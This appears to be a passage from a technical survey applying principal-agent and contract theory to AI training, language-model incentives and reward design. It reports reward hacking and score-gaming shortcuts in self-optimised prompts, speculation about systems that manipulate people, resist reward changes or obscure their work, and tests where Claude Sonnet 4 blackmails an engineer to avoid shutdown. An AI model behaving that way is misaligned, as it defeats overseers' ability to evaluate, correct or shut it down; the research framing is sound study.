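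Molina Concha and colleagues studied a principal that chose both recruitment and pay in Cleanup. There were always five harvesters, and the principal could recruit up to five cleaners and pay them from a tax on the harvesters' rewards, provided the cleaners expected to earn at least zero. The best contract it tried had five cleaners and a 4% tax. Each harvester then earned 49.96, compared with 30.27 without recruitment, while each cleaner earned only 0.28. The cleaners' pay was close to the minimum they would accept, as the theory predicts for a principal that wants to keep costs down.

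The comparison changes the number of workers and the pay at the same time, so it does not show how much of the gain came from the payments. The best contract also used the largest number of recruits allowed, so a larger number might have done better.

### When low pay stops learning

A greedy principal can damage its own interests if its agents are still learning. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* shows this in another version of the Coin Game. Two agents of different skill give up everything they collect and get back a share, the same for both, that the principal chooses at each step. Moving has a fixed cost, and an agent can reject the contract.

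The paper compares a principal that maximises its own profit with one that always pays out two thirds, and with one that also loses reward when wealth is unequal. The second game in the table, Gather-Trade-Build, is a small economy in which agents collect resources, trade them and build houses. The totals include the principal's wealth.

| Principal | Coin Game: total | Coin Game: poorest party | Gather-Trade-Build: total | Gather-Trade-Build: poorest party |
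|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 3.4 | −0.2 | 134.5 | 17.7 |
| Fixed share of two thirds | 45.5 | 11.2 | 180.7 | 38.3 |
| Inequality penalty of 1 | 45.5 | 14.7 | 152.3 | 33.1 |
| Inequality penalty of 0.1 | not reported | not reported | 306.4 | 75.5 |

In the Coin Game, the total was 3.4 and neither agent lost more than 0.2 on average, so the greedy principal earned at most 3.8. With a fixed share of two thirds, it would have kept at least 15. The collapse is therefore a failure of learning rather than successful exploitation. A fully informed agent would accept any contract that just covers its costs, but an inexperienced one may lose money under that contract and learn to reject it before learning to play well. The principal already learned more slowly than the agents to give them time to adapt.

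The inequality penalty prevented the collapse, but its advantage over a fixed share is less clear. In the Coin Game, it produced the same total as the fixed share and left the poorest party somewhat better off. In Gather-Trade-Build, a penalty of 0.1 gave by far the highest total, but the results varied a lot between training runs. A penalty of 1 did worse than the fixed share.

### A program that chooses language models

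Companies that sell generated text by the token can save money by secretly using a cheaper model. Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, address this problem with payments for quality. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, add a choice of effort. Their agent picks one of two language models and a number of tokens *x* to spend. The principal sees only the accuracy of the answers and pays the agent a share α of the answers' value.

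Accuracy rises with *x* but levels off:

> accuracy = M (1 − e^(−k(x − b))),

where M is the model's ceiling, *k* is how fast it approaches the ceiling, and *b* is the number of tokens it needs before it gets anything right. The agent earns α times the accuracy minus the cost of the tokens. As α rises, it spends more tokens, and at some point it may switch to the better and more expensive model.

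Sreenivas and Larson fitted the curve to several small open models and calculated the share at which the agent should switch. They then trained an agent for 2,000 rounds with a bandit algorithm, which learns what option earns the most reward by trial and error. In each round, the agent saw a random share, chose a model and a budget, and earned a reward based on 16 real answers.

| Models | Questions | Predicted switching share | Learned switching share |
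|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B and 3B | Mathematics | 0.367 | 0.409 |
| DeepSeek R1, 1.5B and 7B | Mathematics | 0.731 | 0.817 |
| Gemma 4, E2B and E4B | Mathematics | 0.255 | 0.286 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B and 3B | Several subjects | 0.589 | 0.633 |
| DeepSeek R1, 1.5B and 7B | Several subjects | 0.309 | 0.286 |
| Gemma 4, E2B and E4B | Several subjects | 0.339 | 0.286 |

The errors are mostly around 10–15%, but even an error of that size can substantially reduce the principal's payoff. For the Llama models on mathematics, the fitted curves imply an accuracy of about 47% just below the predicted switching point and 70% just above it. The principal's payoff, measured in points of accuracy after paying the agent, jumps from about 30 to 45 there, so the principal does best by offering the share at which the agent switches. The formula predicts a share of 0.37, but the trained agent switched only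 at about 0.41. A principal that offered 0.37 would therefore have got the smaller model and lost a third of its payoff.

A principal can avoid this mistake by experimenting. Sreenivas and Larson let a principal try 21 possible shares over 3,000 rounds, and it settled on a share close to the predicted optimum. The agent had already finished learning, so the experiment does not show what happens when both learn at once.

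The language models in this experiment are tools, and only the bandit algorithm responds to payments. When Sreenivas and Larson instead prompted a stronger language model to make the agent's choices, it generally picked the right model but not the right number of tokens.

### Language models that only read about the payment

Phelps and Ranson (2023), in *Of Models and Tin Men*, were among the first to run principal-agent experiments with language models. A more precise test comes from Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*. A model can answer a question of its own and earn 0.35. Alternatively, it can pay *k* to uncover a fact that saves its partner from an unsafe choice. The pair then earns a team reward of 1, of which the model gets a share α. Its gain from helping is

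> α − 0.35 − k.

If *k* is 0.10, a selfish model should help only when its share is above 0.45, although helping benefits the pair at any share. Malenfant varied the cost and the share over 3,015 decisions per model, with a scripted partner. Three models switched close to the predicted point:

| How often the model helps | Helping loses 0.05 | Helping breaks even | Helping gains 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
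| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 68.9% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% |

The theory assumes by convention that an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers. The middle column shows that this assumption fits Opus but not Nemotron, which needs a small extra payment.

Two other models, Muse Spark 1.1 and Claude Fable 5, helped more than half the time at every cost and share tested. Fable helped in 97.9% of the decisions where helping left it worse off. Opus helped in 46.3% of such decisions, but far less often when the loss was only 0.05. It must therefore have helped more often when the loss was larger, the opposite of what a selfish agent would do.

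Fable and Opus identified the better-paid option every time when asked, so they had not misunderstood the payoffs. In some of their written explanations, they acknowledged the loss but put the partner's safety first. A principal that assumed such a model was selfish would overpay it for helping, and moderate payments might not discourage it from helping.

The same model can respond differently in another setting. In the full game, two copies of a model can help each other, and both depend on the result. Fable's rate of helping there fell from 55.6% when helping was free to 5.6% at a cost of 0.15. GPT-5.6 Sol still helped 70% of the time at a cost of 0.30, although a selfish agent would stop at 0.15 even if its partner always helped. At 0.30, the two copies do equally well whether both help or both work alone, so Sol behaved more like a member of a team than like a selfish agent.

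Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, found that the older model GPT-4o cooperated too much and responded little to incentives, while the reasoning model o3-mini came closer to maximising its payoff. They then fine-tuned models on examples of optimal play for a stated set of preferences. This can make a model behave like the agent in the theory, but the model learns by imitation and never earns a payment.

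Promising a model a reward for trying harder may have no effect. In 240 runs on everyday assistant tasks, *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) found no detectable effect of incentive wording in the prompt on the success rate. Changing the models' resources did have an effect, raising success on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100% at 4.8 times the cost. Su treats resource allocation as a form of incentive, but a model with more computing power may do better whether or not it responds to rewards.

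Su's and Malenfant's results are compatible. The payment in Malenfant's game changes which of two options is better for the model, while the promised reward in Su's tasks gives the model a reason to do what it was presumably already trying to do.

### Accepting contracts

The theory also assumes that an agent rejects a contract that leaves it worse off. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested this with nine models in 9,840 negotiations between a buyer that knows the demand for a product and a seller that does not. The least capable tier accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with at most 0.6% for the more capable tiers. A simple calculation of each side's profit before signing would prevent these mistakes.

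Wording can also matter when the payments are equivalent. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) repeats an experiment in which a manufacturer offers a retailer either a fixed fee plus a price per unit or an equivalent quantity discount. People reject the contract more often when they see the fixed fee. Some language models instead had trouble with the discount, which combines the fee and the price into one formula and so made the best retail price harder to calculate. This difficulty, rather than a judgment about fairness, changed their choices.

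### Optimising a model for its score

Malenfant also let models revise their own instructions. After each batch of games, a model received a record of its behaviour and the scores, then proposed a new prompt. This leaves the weights unchanged but, like training, favours whatever earns a higher score.

With the new prompts, Muse's team success rate rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the rate at which it paid for the hidden fact fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The unsafe option in these games always had the highest visible value. Based on this pattern, the new prompts instructed Muse to choose the second-highest option. When Malenfant removed the pattern, team success fell to 12.5%, and when the lowest-valued option became the unsafe one, it fell to zero. With its original prompt, Muse succeeded 89.1% and 100% of the time in these two cases, respectively.

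Opus reached 100% with each of three optimised prompts. One prompt made Opus pay for the fact every time, and Opus still succeeded after the pattern changed. The other two prompts relied on the pattern and failed in the same way as Muse's.

An agent in the theory would behave this way. No payment based on outcomes can induce a costly action if a less costly one produces the same outcomes. The score rewarded team success and penalised finding the fact, so the shortcut earned a higher score for as long as it worked.

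To fix this, Malenfant changes the games used to optimise the prompts. Each set contains games that look identical but have different unsafe options, and a prompt's score depends on its worst result in the set. A model that relies on visible values must therefore fail in at least one game. Paying for the fact earns extra credit only if it beats the best alternative in every game of the set. With prompts optimised this way, all five models tested kept paying for the fact when the pattern changed. Muse and Opus also used the fact correctly, but the smaller open models often failed to act on the warning they received.

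## Training reward as an incomplete contract

Developers who train an AI system by reinforcement learning choose a reward function to score its behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare this with hiring someone. The designer is the principal, the trained system is the agent, and the reward function is the contract. A complete contract would set the right reward for every action in every state of the world. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that neither employers nor AI designers can write one, so designers should expect gaps in the reward function and plan for them.

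An incomplete contract leaves out something the principal cares about, even if the principal can see it. OpenAI, for example, once rewarded a program for the points it scored in a boat-racing game. The program learned to circle around a group of targets and never finished the race. Hidden action is a different problem. In the running example, the contract covers both possible outcomes, but success doesn't prove effort.

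### Why the gaps remain

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield match the reasons economists give for incomplete contracts with reasons for faulty reward functions:

| Why contracts have gaps | Counterpart in reward design |
|---|---|
| The parties cannot foresee every situation | The designer overlooks side effects |
| Drafting more terms costs too much | Further engineering costs too much |
| A court could not verify what happened | No known method can train the system on the intended reward |
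| The parties expect to renegotiate later | The designer expects to revise the reward |
| The parties leave disputes to a court | A third party will fill in the reward later |
| One party hides information | The designer withholds data on purpose, or an advanced system hides information to protect its current reward |

The analogy between training reward and a court-enforced contract is loose, because a designer can reward anything they can measure, whether or not a judge could verify it. A contract cannot reward courtesy that no judge could verify, even when both parties know how courteous the worker was.

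Employees have their own interests, whereas a designer chooses an AI system's goal. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge this difference but argue that the system is given the goal in its reward function, which may differ from the one the designer intended, and that any such gap creates a conflict of interest. They call a system weakly strategic if it only scores well on a faulty reward, and strongly strategic if it would also manipulate people or resist changes to its reward.

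### Borrowing from economics and law

In the one-step running example, the principal could avoid the incentive problem by selling the project to the agent for 0.6. The AI equivalent would be giving the system the true human utility function, which nobody can write down. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore suggest a partial version, in which the reward also depends on the wider consequences of the system's actions. A program that tags photographs for a social network might also earn reward for advertising revenue and lose reward for bad publicity. Such a reward would have penalised Google's program for tagging Black people as gorillas. But these wider measures are proxies for what people value, whereas a buyer of the project gets the actual proceeds.

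Their ideas for strongly strategic systems are more speculative. An employee has less reason to investigate a problem if the employer knows enough to overrule the result, so an employer can sometimes gain by staying uninformed. An AI system that expects people to overrule it may likewise have less reason to gather or share information, but people need that information to supervise it. A system that resists a new reward may also need compensation for the change, and its original reward would determine how much. A badly aligned system loses more when a person overrides its choices, so willingness to ask for human input could be evidence of good alignment, although a system could fake this evidence by asking only when it expects the person to agree.

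Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield expect more from contract law. Suppose a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room, and one day there is a vase in its path. The robot knocks the vase over because the vase doesn't affect its reward. If a person were paid per box under a contract that didn't mention vases, law and custom would supply the missing term, and the person would walk around the vase to avoid paying for the damage, losing the job or feeling guilty.

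They conjecture that AI systems will need a similar ability to predict what a community would condemn, and to count that condemnation as a penalty. A fixed list of norms would not be enough. For example, if the boxes contain medical equipment that patients urgently need, perhaps the robot should break the vase. The proposal gives no method for building such a system, and *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* describes it as mostly a conceptual framework.

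### When a partial goal does harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) give the analogy a mathematical form in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. A person values several attributes of the world, and limited resources prevent all of them from being high at once. The person gives a robot a proxy goal that includes only some of these attributes, and the robot raises the proxy as far as it can. If the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the robot could lower it further to raise the proxy.

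The final state may still be better than the first. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the person's utility must eventually fall below any given level *u* under two conditions:

- The feasible states with a utility of at least *u* form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or makes things worse than *u*.
- At least one attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough.

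For example, the first condition holds if attributes contribute separately to utility and to resource use, each unit of an attribute uses at least some minimum amount of resources, and the utility gained per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows.

Suppose a recommendation system affects a person's engagement s₁ and well-being s₂. Resources are limited, so s₁ + s₂ ≤ 10, and the person's utility is −e^(−s₁) − e^(−s₂). The proxy measures only engagement, and the system starts at (2, 8).

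| Engagement | Well-being | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | −0.136 |
| 5 | 5 | −0.013 |
| 8 | 2 | −0.136 |
| 10 | 0 | −1.000 |
| 12 | −2 | −7.39 |
| 15 | −5 | −148.4 |

The system raises utility at first, and utility peaks at (5, 5), halfway down the well-being scale. The final utility depends on how far well-being can fall. It is −0.051 if the minimum is 3, which is still better than at the start, but −148.4 if the minimum is −5. If utility were simply s₁ + s₂, every row would have a utility of 10 and the system would do no harm, because an equally valuable unit of engagement would offset each unit of well-being lost.

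Unlimited loss therefore requires both an incomplete proxy and something valuable that can keep getting worse. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example of a recommendation system, the person's utility is the sum of four attributes, whose squares may add to at most 100. This constraint makes sense in their model only if no attribute is negative, so the loss is limited. If the proxy is the sum of two attributes, the person ends with a utility of 14.1, compared with a possible 20. A person who started below 14.1 would be better off.

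One remedy is to make the robot leave the other attributes unchanged. It can then use only spare resources, and there are none at (2, 8). Another is to update the proxy regularly so that it includes the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resources. In the example, the person would keep engagement as the goal until both attributes reached 5, and then stop.

Updating the proxy works only if the robot doesn't waste resources and the person checks often enough, sees every attribute and knows what each is worth. If the robot might be wasteful, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. In this model, a proxy is incomplete because the person can give the robot only limited information at a time, but in practice designers may not know what they have left out.

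### Work that nobody measures

A partial contract can do harm even if nothing gets worse without limit. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider a teacher who divides time between basic skills, which a test measures, and creative thinking, which it doesn't. The best bonus per unit of measured work is

> α₁ = (B₁ − B₂ C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + ησ² (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are what one more unit of measured and unmeasured work is worth to the principal. The C terms are second derivatives of the teacher's cost of effort, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured work that each extra unit of measured work displaces. The denominator lowers the bonus if the teacher is risk-averse (η) and the test is noisy (σ²), and it equals 1 if the test has no noise.

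Suppose both kinds of teaching are worth 1 per hour, and each extra hour on basic skills displaces half an hour of creative thinking. The best bonus is then 0.5, even with a perfect test. If each extra hour displaced more than an hour of creative thinking, the principal would do best to penalise good test results. If work on basic skills made teaching creative thinking easier, the best bonus would be above 1.

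The formula requires that the teacher do some of the unmeasured work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will work up to a point for a fixed wage and divide that time as the principal asks. If the unmeasured work is essential and all hours are equally tiring, any bonus for the measured work makes the agent abandon the unmeasured work, so the principal should pay only a fixed wage. The principal can also give the measurable tasks to one worker and the rest to another.

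Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the same reasoning to a self-driving car. Designers can easily reward speed but not courtesy to other drivers, so they may have to reward speed less than they would if driving fast were the car's only task.

### Reward hacking as an equilibrium

Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the designer wanted. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, use the multitask model to argue that it is inevitable. They start from five axioms:

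1. The quality of the agent's work has at least two dimensions.
2. The evaluation captures only K of the N dimensions.
3. The agent's behaviour responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent has a limited amount of effort to divide among the dimensions.
5. With T tools, there are at least T + αT(T−1)/2 dimensions, where α is the share of pairs of tools that interact.

Their results also depend on a premise about what the agent maximises. Let wᵢ be the value of dimension *i* to the principal and rᵢ its weight in the reward. The agent acts as if the weight of dimension *i* were

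> λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation covers it, and (1 − λ)wᵢ if it does not.

The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the evaluation, rather than the principal's own goals, drives the agent. The distortion index Dᵢ is the agent's weight on dimension i divided by wᵢ. It is lowest for the dimensions the evaluation does not cover, where it always equals 1 − λ.

If effort has diminishing returns, the agent puts less than the ideal effort into every dimension that the evaluation misses. This conclusion follows mostly from the added premise, which gives those dimensions too little weight. The axioms alone do not imply it. An evaluator could report a single number, Σᵢ wᵢqᵢ, where qᵢ is the quality of dimension *i* and wᵢ is the weight the principal gives it. This satisfies the second axiom with K = 1, yet an agent that maximises this number does what the principal wants. Wang and Huang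 object that a single score leaves most directions uncontrolled, but the principal's objective in their model is also a single number, so the score only needs to give each dimension the right weight.

Wang and Huang also state that, when all dimensions respond to effort in the same way, the agent overinvests in any dimension whose index is above 1. This is wrong because effort is limited, so a dimension's share also depends on the weights of the others. Suppose there are three dimensions, each worth 1 to the principal, and quality is the square root of effort. The evaluation covers two of them, with weights of 2 and 4, and λ is one half. The indices are then 1.5, 2.5 and 0.5. Ideally, each dimension would get a third of the effort, but the agent gives them 26%, 71% and 3%. The first dimension gets too little even though its index is above 1. The correct threshold in this example is about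 1.71.

The index is still useful for ranking risks. For example, if human raters prefer agreeable answers to accurate ones, the reward gives too much weight to pleasing the user, and the index shows that flattery is a risk. Designers can calculate a reward model's weights directly, but they have to estimate λ and the true values.

The claim that coverage falls as tools are added is mostly arithmetic. The number of dimensions grows with the square of the number of tools, and Wang and Huang assume that spending on evaluation grows more slowly. They go on to claim that reward hacking becomes more severe without bound, which doesn't follow. Suppose half of all pairs of tools interact, the evaluation covers three dimensions per tool, every wᵢ and rᵢ is 1, λ is one half, and quality is again the square root of effort:

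| Tools | Dimensions | Covered | Loss of value compared with the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32.5 | 92% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 2,575 | 12% | 3.9% |
| 1,000 | 250,750 | 1.2% | 0.6% |

As the agent gets more tools, the loss rises and then falls, because an evaluation that misses almost everything can no longer draw much effort away from the rest. The agent then acts mainly on the principal's goals, which Wang and Huang assume it partly shares. If the evaluation were the agent's only motive (λ = 1), the loss would keep growing and would reach 66% with 100 tools, but their model excludes this case. More tools could still be dangerous if λ is close to 1. Wang and Huang suggest testing this by giving the same agent more tools and measuring the quality of the work that the evaluation doesn't cover, but they report no such test.

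They also conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent would start spending effort to make its work harder to evaluate. Better evaluation might then be self-defeating, but they offer only a partial argument for this.

### Free rewards and an agent that cannot refuse

Much of the theory of payment design, including least-payment contracts and rent, depends on the employer losing whatever it pays. A training reward, by contrast, is only a number. A designer can multiply every reward by ten at no expense and without changing which policy is best. Limited liability does not apply either, because the designer can make rewards negative.

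The multitask argument still holds despite this objection because it concerns what the principal can measure, not what it pays. In the teacher example, the bonus is only 0.5 even though a larger one would merely transfer money from the principal to the teacher. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stańczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) points out that measurement is also expensive in AI training because people have to judge many answers. Designers also often penalise a language model for moving too far from its original behaviour, so changing its behaviour again has a downside.

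An AI system in training cannot turn down its reward function, so there is no participation constraint. Stańczak and colleagues suggest that a language model in effect rejects the contract when it fails to converge on the desired output, but this failure is a learning problem rather than a refusal. An employer can persuade a reluctant worker to accept a contract by adding a fixed sum to every payment. Adding a fixed number to every reward, however, does not change the best policy in a task of fixed length, and there is no reason to expect it to make a failed training run succeed.

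### Training changes the agent

Training changes the agent itself, whereas a contract changes which actions are best for an agent whose preferences stay the same. Behaviour learned in training can therefore continue after the rewards stop. What the agent learns also depends on earlier stages of training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave them identical alignment training. The models could end up with different values. Workers can also respond differently to the same contract, but an employer usually has to take them as they are, while a developer can change a model before rewarding it.

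A trained system does not necessarily pursue reward. Training makes the behaviour that led to reward more likely, and that behaviour may be aimed at something that usually accompanied the reward. Suppose a program earns a reward for leaving a maze, and the exit is always green. It may learn to look for green objects, and keep doing so in a maze where the exit is red. An agent that pursued the reward would go to the red exit. A contract's payments can therefore be used to predict what an agent will do in new situations only if the agent still pursues those payments there.

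Whether reinforcement learning produces agents that pursue reward is disputed. The forum discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target* cites an argument by the writer Gwern that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do make reward the target. A program that picks the action with the highest Q-value comes close to the agent in contract theory, as long as its estimates are accurate. Language models are harder to classify. A model that passes a program's tests by writing the expected answers into the code earns a high score, but it may be aiming for passing tests rather than reward, or just repeating a habit acquired in training. Language models have also learned about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so this training could strengthen any tendency to reason about it.

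Wang and Huang require only that the agent act as if it maximised their weighted sum, so they make no claim about its motives. This is reasonable where the agent behaves as it did in training, but its behaviour elsewhere has to be tested.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from tests of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The model misbehaved in 22% of cases. Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas reduced this only to 15%. When the examples also explained the model's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

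Training the model to advise people on their dilemmas worked just as well, even though the model faced no dilemma itself in these examples. This training used 3 million tokens of text instead of 85 million, and it also led to better results on a broader set of alignment tests. Training directly on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. In another experiment, the benefits of training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, lasted through later reinforcement learning.

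Most of these experiments trained models to imitate examples rather than to earn rewards, though Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects when they used the same situations in reinforcement learning. The results fit Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's idea that an agent needs principles to fill the gaps in its instructions. But the principles here came from a company's document, whereas Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want systems that can work out the norms of any community they are in. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack if its training rewarded hacking.

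## Choosing the reward for a model that only partly follows it

A designer who can measure exactly what they want may still get better results by training an AI system on a different reward. A reward both defines success and guides learning, and one function is guaranteed to do both well only if the system follows it perfectly. Real systems don't, because they plan a limited number of steps ahead, observe only part of their surroundings, or stay close to their earlier behaviour.

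### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave the problem a formal definition. Take a learning agent, a set of environments and a measure F of how well the agent's lifetime went. Each reward function *r* produces some lifetime h(r), and the optimal reward is

> r* = argmaxᵣ E[F(h(r))].

The agent learns only from *r* and never sees F.

In Singh and colleagues' experiment, an agent lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. F counts the time steps on which the agent is not hungry. Drinking adds nothing to F, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions on an agent that used Q-learning for 75,000 steps. Every reward function that beat the best hunger-only one also penalised thirst. The best penalty was small, at 0.04 per step, because a much larger one gave drinking too much weight.

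*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) traced such gains to the agent's limits. In one task, food may be up to eight steps away, but the agent plans only a few steps ahead. If it is rewarded only for eating, it wanders at random whenever the food is farther away than it can plan. An extra reward for actions it has not taken recently makes it search systematically. This reward doesn't help an agent that plans eight steps ahead, which already behaves perfectly, or one that cannot plan at all.

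Other experiments limited what the agent could see or model:

| Food eaten per 1,000 steps | Reward for eating only | Best reward found | Reference agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent sees food only when it reaches it | 0.01 | 74.5 | 115.3 |
| Agent cannot tell two dark locations apart | 13.8 | 89.5 | 90.3 |
| Agent's model misses how the wind depends on the food's location | 33.5 | 80.6 | 82.6 |

In the first case, the reference agent remembers where it has already looked. In the other two, it takes the best route around the trouble spot. The best reward in those two cases included a penalty for going where the agent's model predicts badly, so the agent learned to take the detour. In a fifth experiment, the agent was limited by its learning algorithm and a coarse approximation of the Q-function, and an extra reward again helped in most cases.

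Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits gains nothing from a separate reward. None of their agents has goals of its own, so the designer has no conflict of interest to overcome.

### A language model tied to its starting point

When developers train a language model on a reward, they usually penalise it for departing from the base model they started with, which helps to keep its language fluent. For a given prompt, let ρ(y) be the probability of answer *y* under the new policy and ρ₀(y) its probability under the base model. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

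> KL(ρ, ρ₀) = Σᵧ ρ(y) log [ρ(y)/ρ₀(y)],

which is zero if the two policies are the same and grows as they move apart. The model maximises its average reward minus β times this penalty. The solution is

> ρ(y) = ρ₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* gives an example with β = 1. Asked a political question, the base model gives a left-leaning answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the left-leaning answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. If these values serve as the reward, the odds of a neutral answer are multiplied by e ≈ 2.7, which raises its probability to only 23%. With rewards of 0 and 3 instead, the probability rises to 69%, and the user's average utility is 1.69 rather than 1.23.

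The base model's habits act like an agent's own interests. An answer that the base model is nine times as likely to give has an advantage of β log 9, or about 2.2 units of reward. The true difference in utility is only 1, which is too small to offset that advantage. Every increase in the difference in reward shifts the model's probabilities a little, whereas the agent in the running example switches all at once when the reward reaches some level.

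Exaggeration helps here only because the user's utility leaves out the penalty. The KL divergence is 0.07 with the true values and 1.00 with the exaggerated ones. If the designer also subtracted the penalty from the utility, the true values would score 1.16 and the exaggerated ones 0.69, below the base model's 1.10. The exaggerated reward makes sense if the penalty is a crude safeguard that is too strict for this prompt, but not if it measures a real loss of quality. With only two answers, the designer could get the same result by cutting β to a third of its value.

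### The best bounded reward

The paper requires every reward to lie between 0 and a bound B, because a designer who ignored the penalty would otherwise make the neutral answer's reward as large as possible. It proves that, apart from ties, the best reward is then B for answers whose true utility u(y) is above a threshold *m* and 0 for answers below it.

The proof asks what happens when the designer slightly raises the reward for one answer. The user's average utility changes at the rate

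> (1/β) ρ(y) [u(y) − average utility].

Raising an answer's reward therefore helps if the answer is better than the model's current average, and hurts if it is worse. The designer should give the highest allowed reward to answers whose utility is above a threshold and the lowest to those below it. At the optimum, this threshold must equal the average utility that results from using it. The example meets this condition with B = 3, since the average of 1.69 lies between the two utilities.

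To find the threshold, the designer looks for the *m* at which

> Σᵧ ρ₀(y) w(y) [u(y) − m] = 0,

where w(y) is exp(B/β) if u(y) is at least *m* and 1 otherwise. The left-hand side falls steadily as *m* rises, so the designer can find the solution by repeatedly halving an interval. In the example, the sum is 0.55 at m = 1.5 and −0.17 at m = 1.75, so the threshold lies in between. In practice, a sample of answers from the base model replaces the full sum.

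The threshold depends on how often the base model already gives each answer. Suppose three answers are worth 1, 2 and 3, and the base model gives them with probabilities of 89%, 10% and 1%. The threshold is then 1.78, so the designer should reward the second-best answer as much as the best. Rewarding only the best would reduce the average utility from 1.78 to 1.42, because the base model so rarely gives that answer. If the probabilities were 50%, 10% and 40%, the threshold would be 2.87 and the second-best answer would get no reward.

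### What replaces the payment budget

The bound B replaces a payment budget and limits influence rather than spending. No answer can become more than exp(B/β) times as likely as before, a factor of about 20 in the example, and the KL divergence cannot exceed B/β. When a model chooses each token separately, the paper's limit is T times as large for an answer of T tokens, so it is loose for long answers.

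The paper likens the reward range from 0 to B to limited liability, but only the width of the range matters, because adding the same number to every reward leaves the policy unchanged.

Other work on reward design uses different costs. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* subtracts the cost of side payments from the principal's objective, as in an ordinary contract. In *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (2022), the cost is the distance between the new reward function and the original one, so both raising and lowering a reward add to the cost.

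### Tests on language models

The experiments steer a model while it writes, without changing its weights. They replace the sharp threshold with a smooth curve,

> r(y) = B / (1 + exp(−α [u(y) − m])),

where α sets the steepness. A publicly available reward model stands in for the user's utility. In the main method, called ARGS, the reward model scores ten candidates for the next token, and the program picks the one with the best combination of score and base-model probability.

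The baselines are the raw scores and two simple ways of rescaling them. One stretches the scores between their minimum and maximum, and the other subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. The table shows the average score of the finished answers on two sets of prompts:

| Model and prompts | Base model | Raw scores | Minimum–maximum | Mean and deviation | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
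| Qwen3-8B, HH-RLHF | 2.76 | 3.23 | 3.24 | 3.02 | 3.33 |
| Qwen3-8B, SHP | 2.95 | 3.26 | 3.14 | 3.15 | 3.40 |
| Llama3-8B, HH-RLHF | −0.24 | 1.87 | 1.84 | 0.37 | 2.04 |
| Llama3-8B, SHP | 1.62 | 2.97 | 3.20 | 2.83 | 3.29 |

The threshold gave the best results every time, though most of the improvement over the base model came from steering itself. A second steering method gave similar results with Qwen but didn't improve Llama, even with raw scores. Setting the threshold to the samples' average score worked less well than using the calculated threshold (3.30 against 3.40 with ARGS on the SHP prompts).

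The same reward model guided the answers and scored them, so the paper also used GPT-4 as a judge on 300 prompts per comparison. GPT-4 rated the threshold method's answer at least as good as the alternative in 67% of comparisons with raw scores, 70% with minimum–maximum scaling and 67% with the third baseline. These figures include ties, so they are weaker evidence than they look. Two equally good methods would also reach 67% if a third of the comparisons were ties.

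The experiments also depart from the theorem, which concerns a model that picks whole answers at random according to the formula above. The program in the experiments always picks the highest-scoring token, so its choices do switch abruptly. Choosing between the two political answers, it would never give the neutral one with the true utilities and would always give it with the exaggerated ones. This may partly explain why a very sharp threshold did worse than a smooth one when B was large, even though the sharp threshold is best according to the theorem.

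### When the reward model is wrong

The theory assumes the user's utility is known, but a reward model only estimates it. Optimising the estimate too hard can make answers worse. In the paper, increasing the weight on raw scores raised the average score, but the share of answers that GPT-4 rated at least as good as the base model's fell below 40%. Capping the score at 2 per token prevented this.

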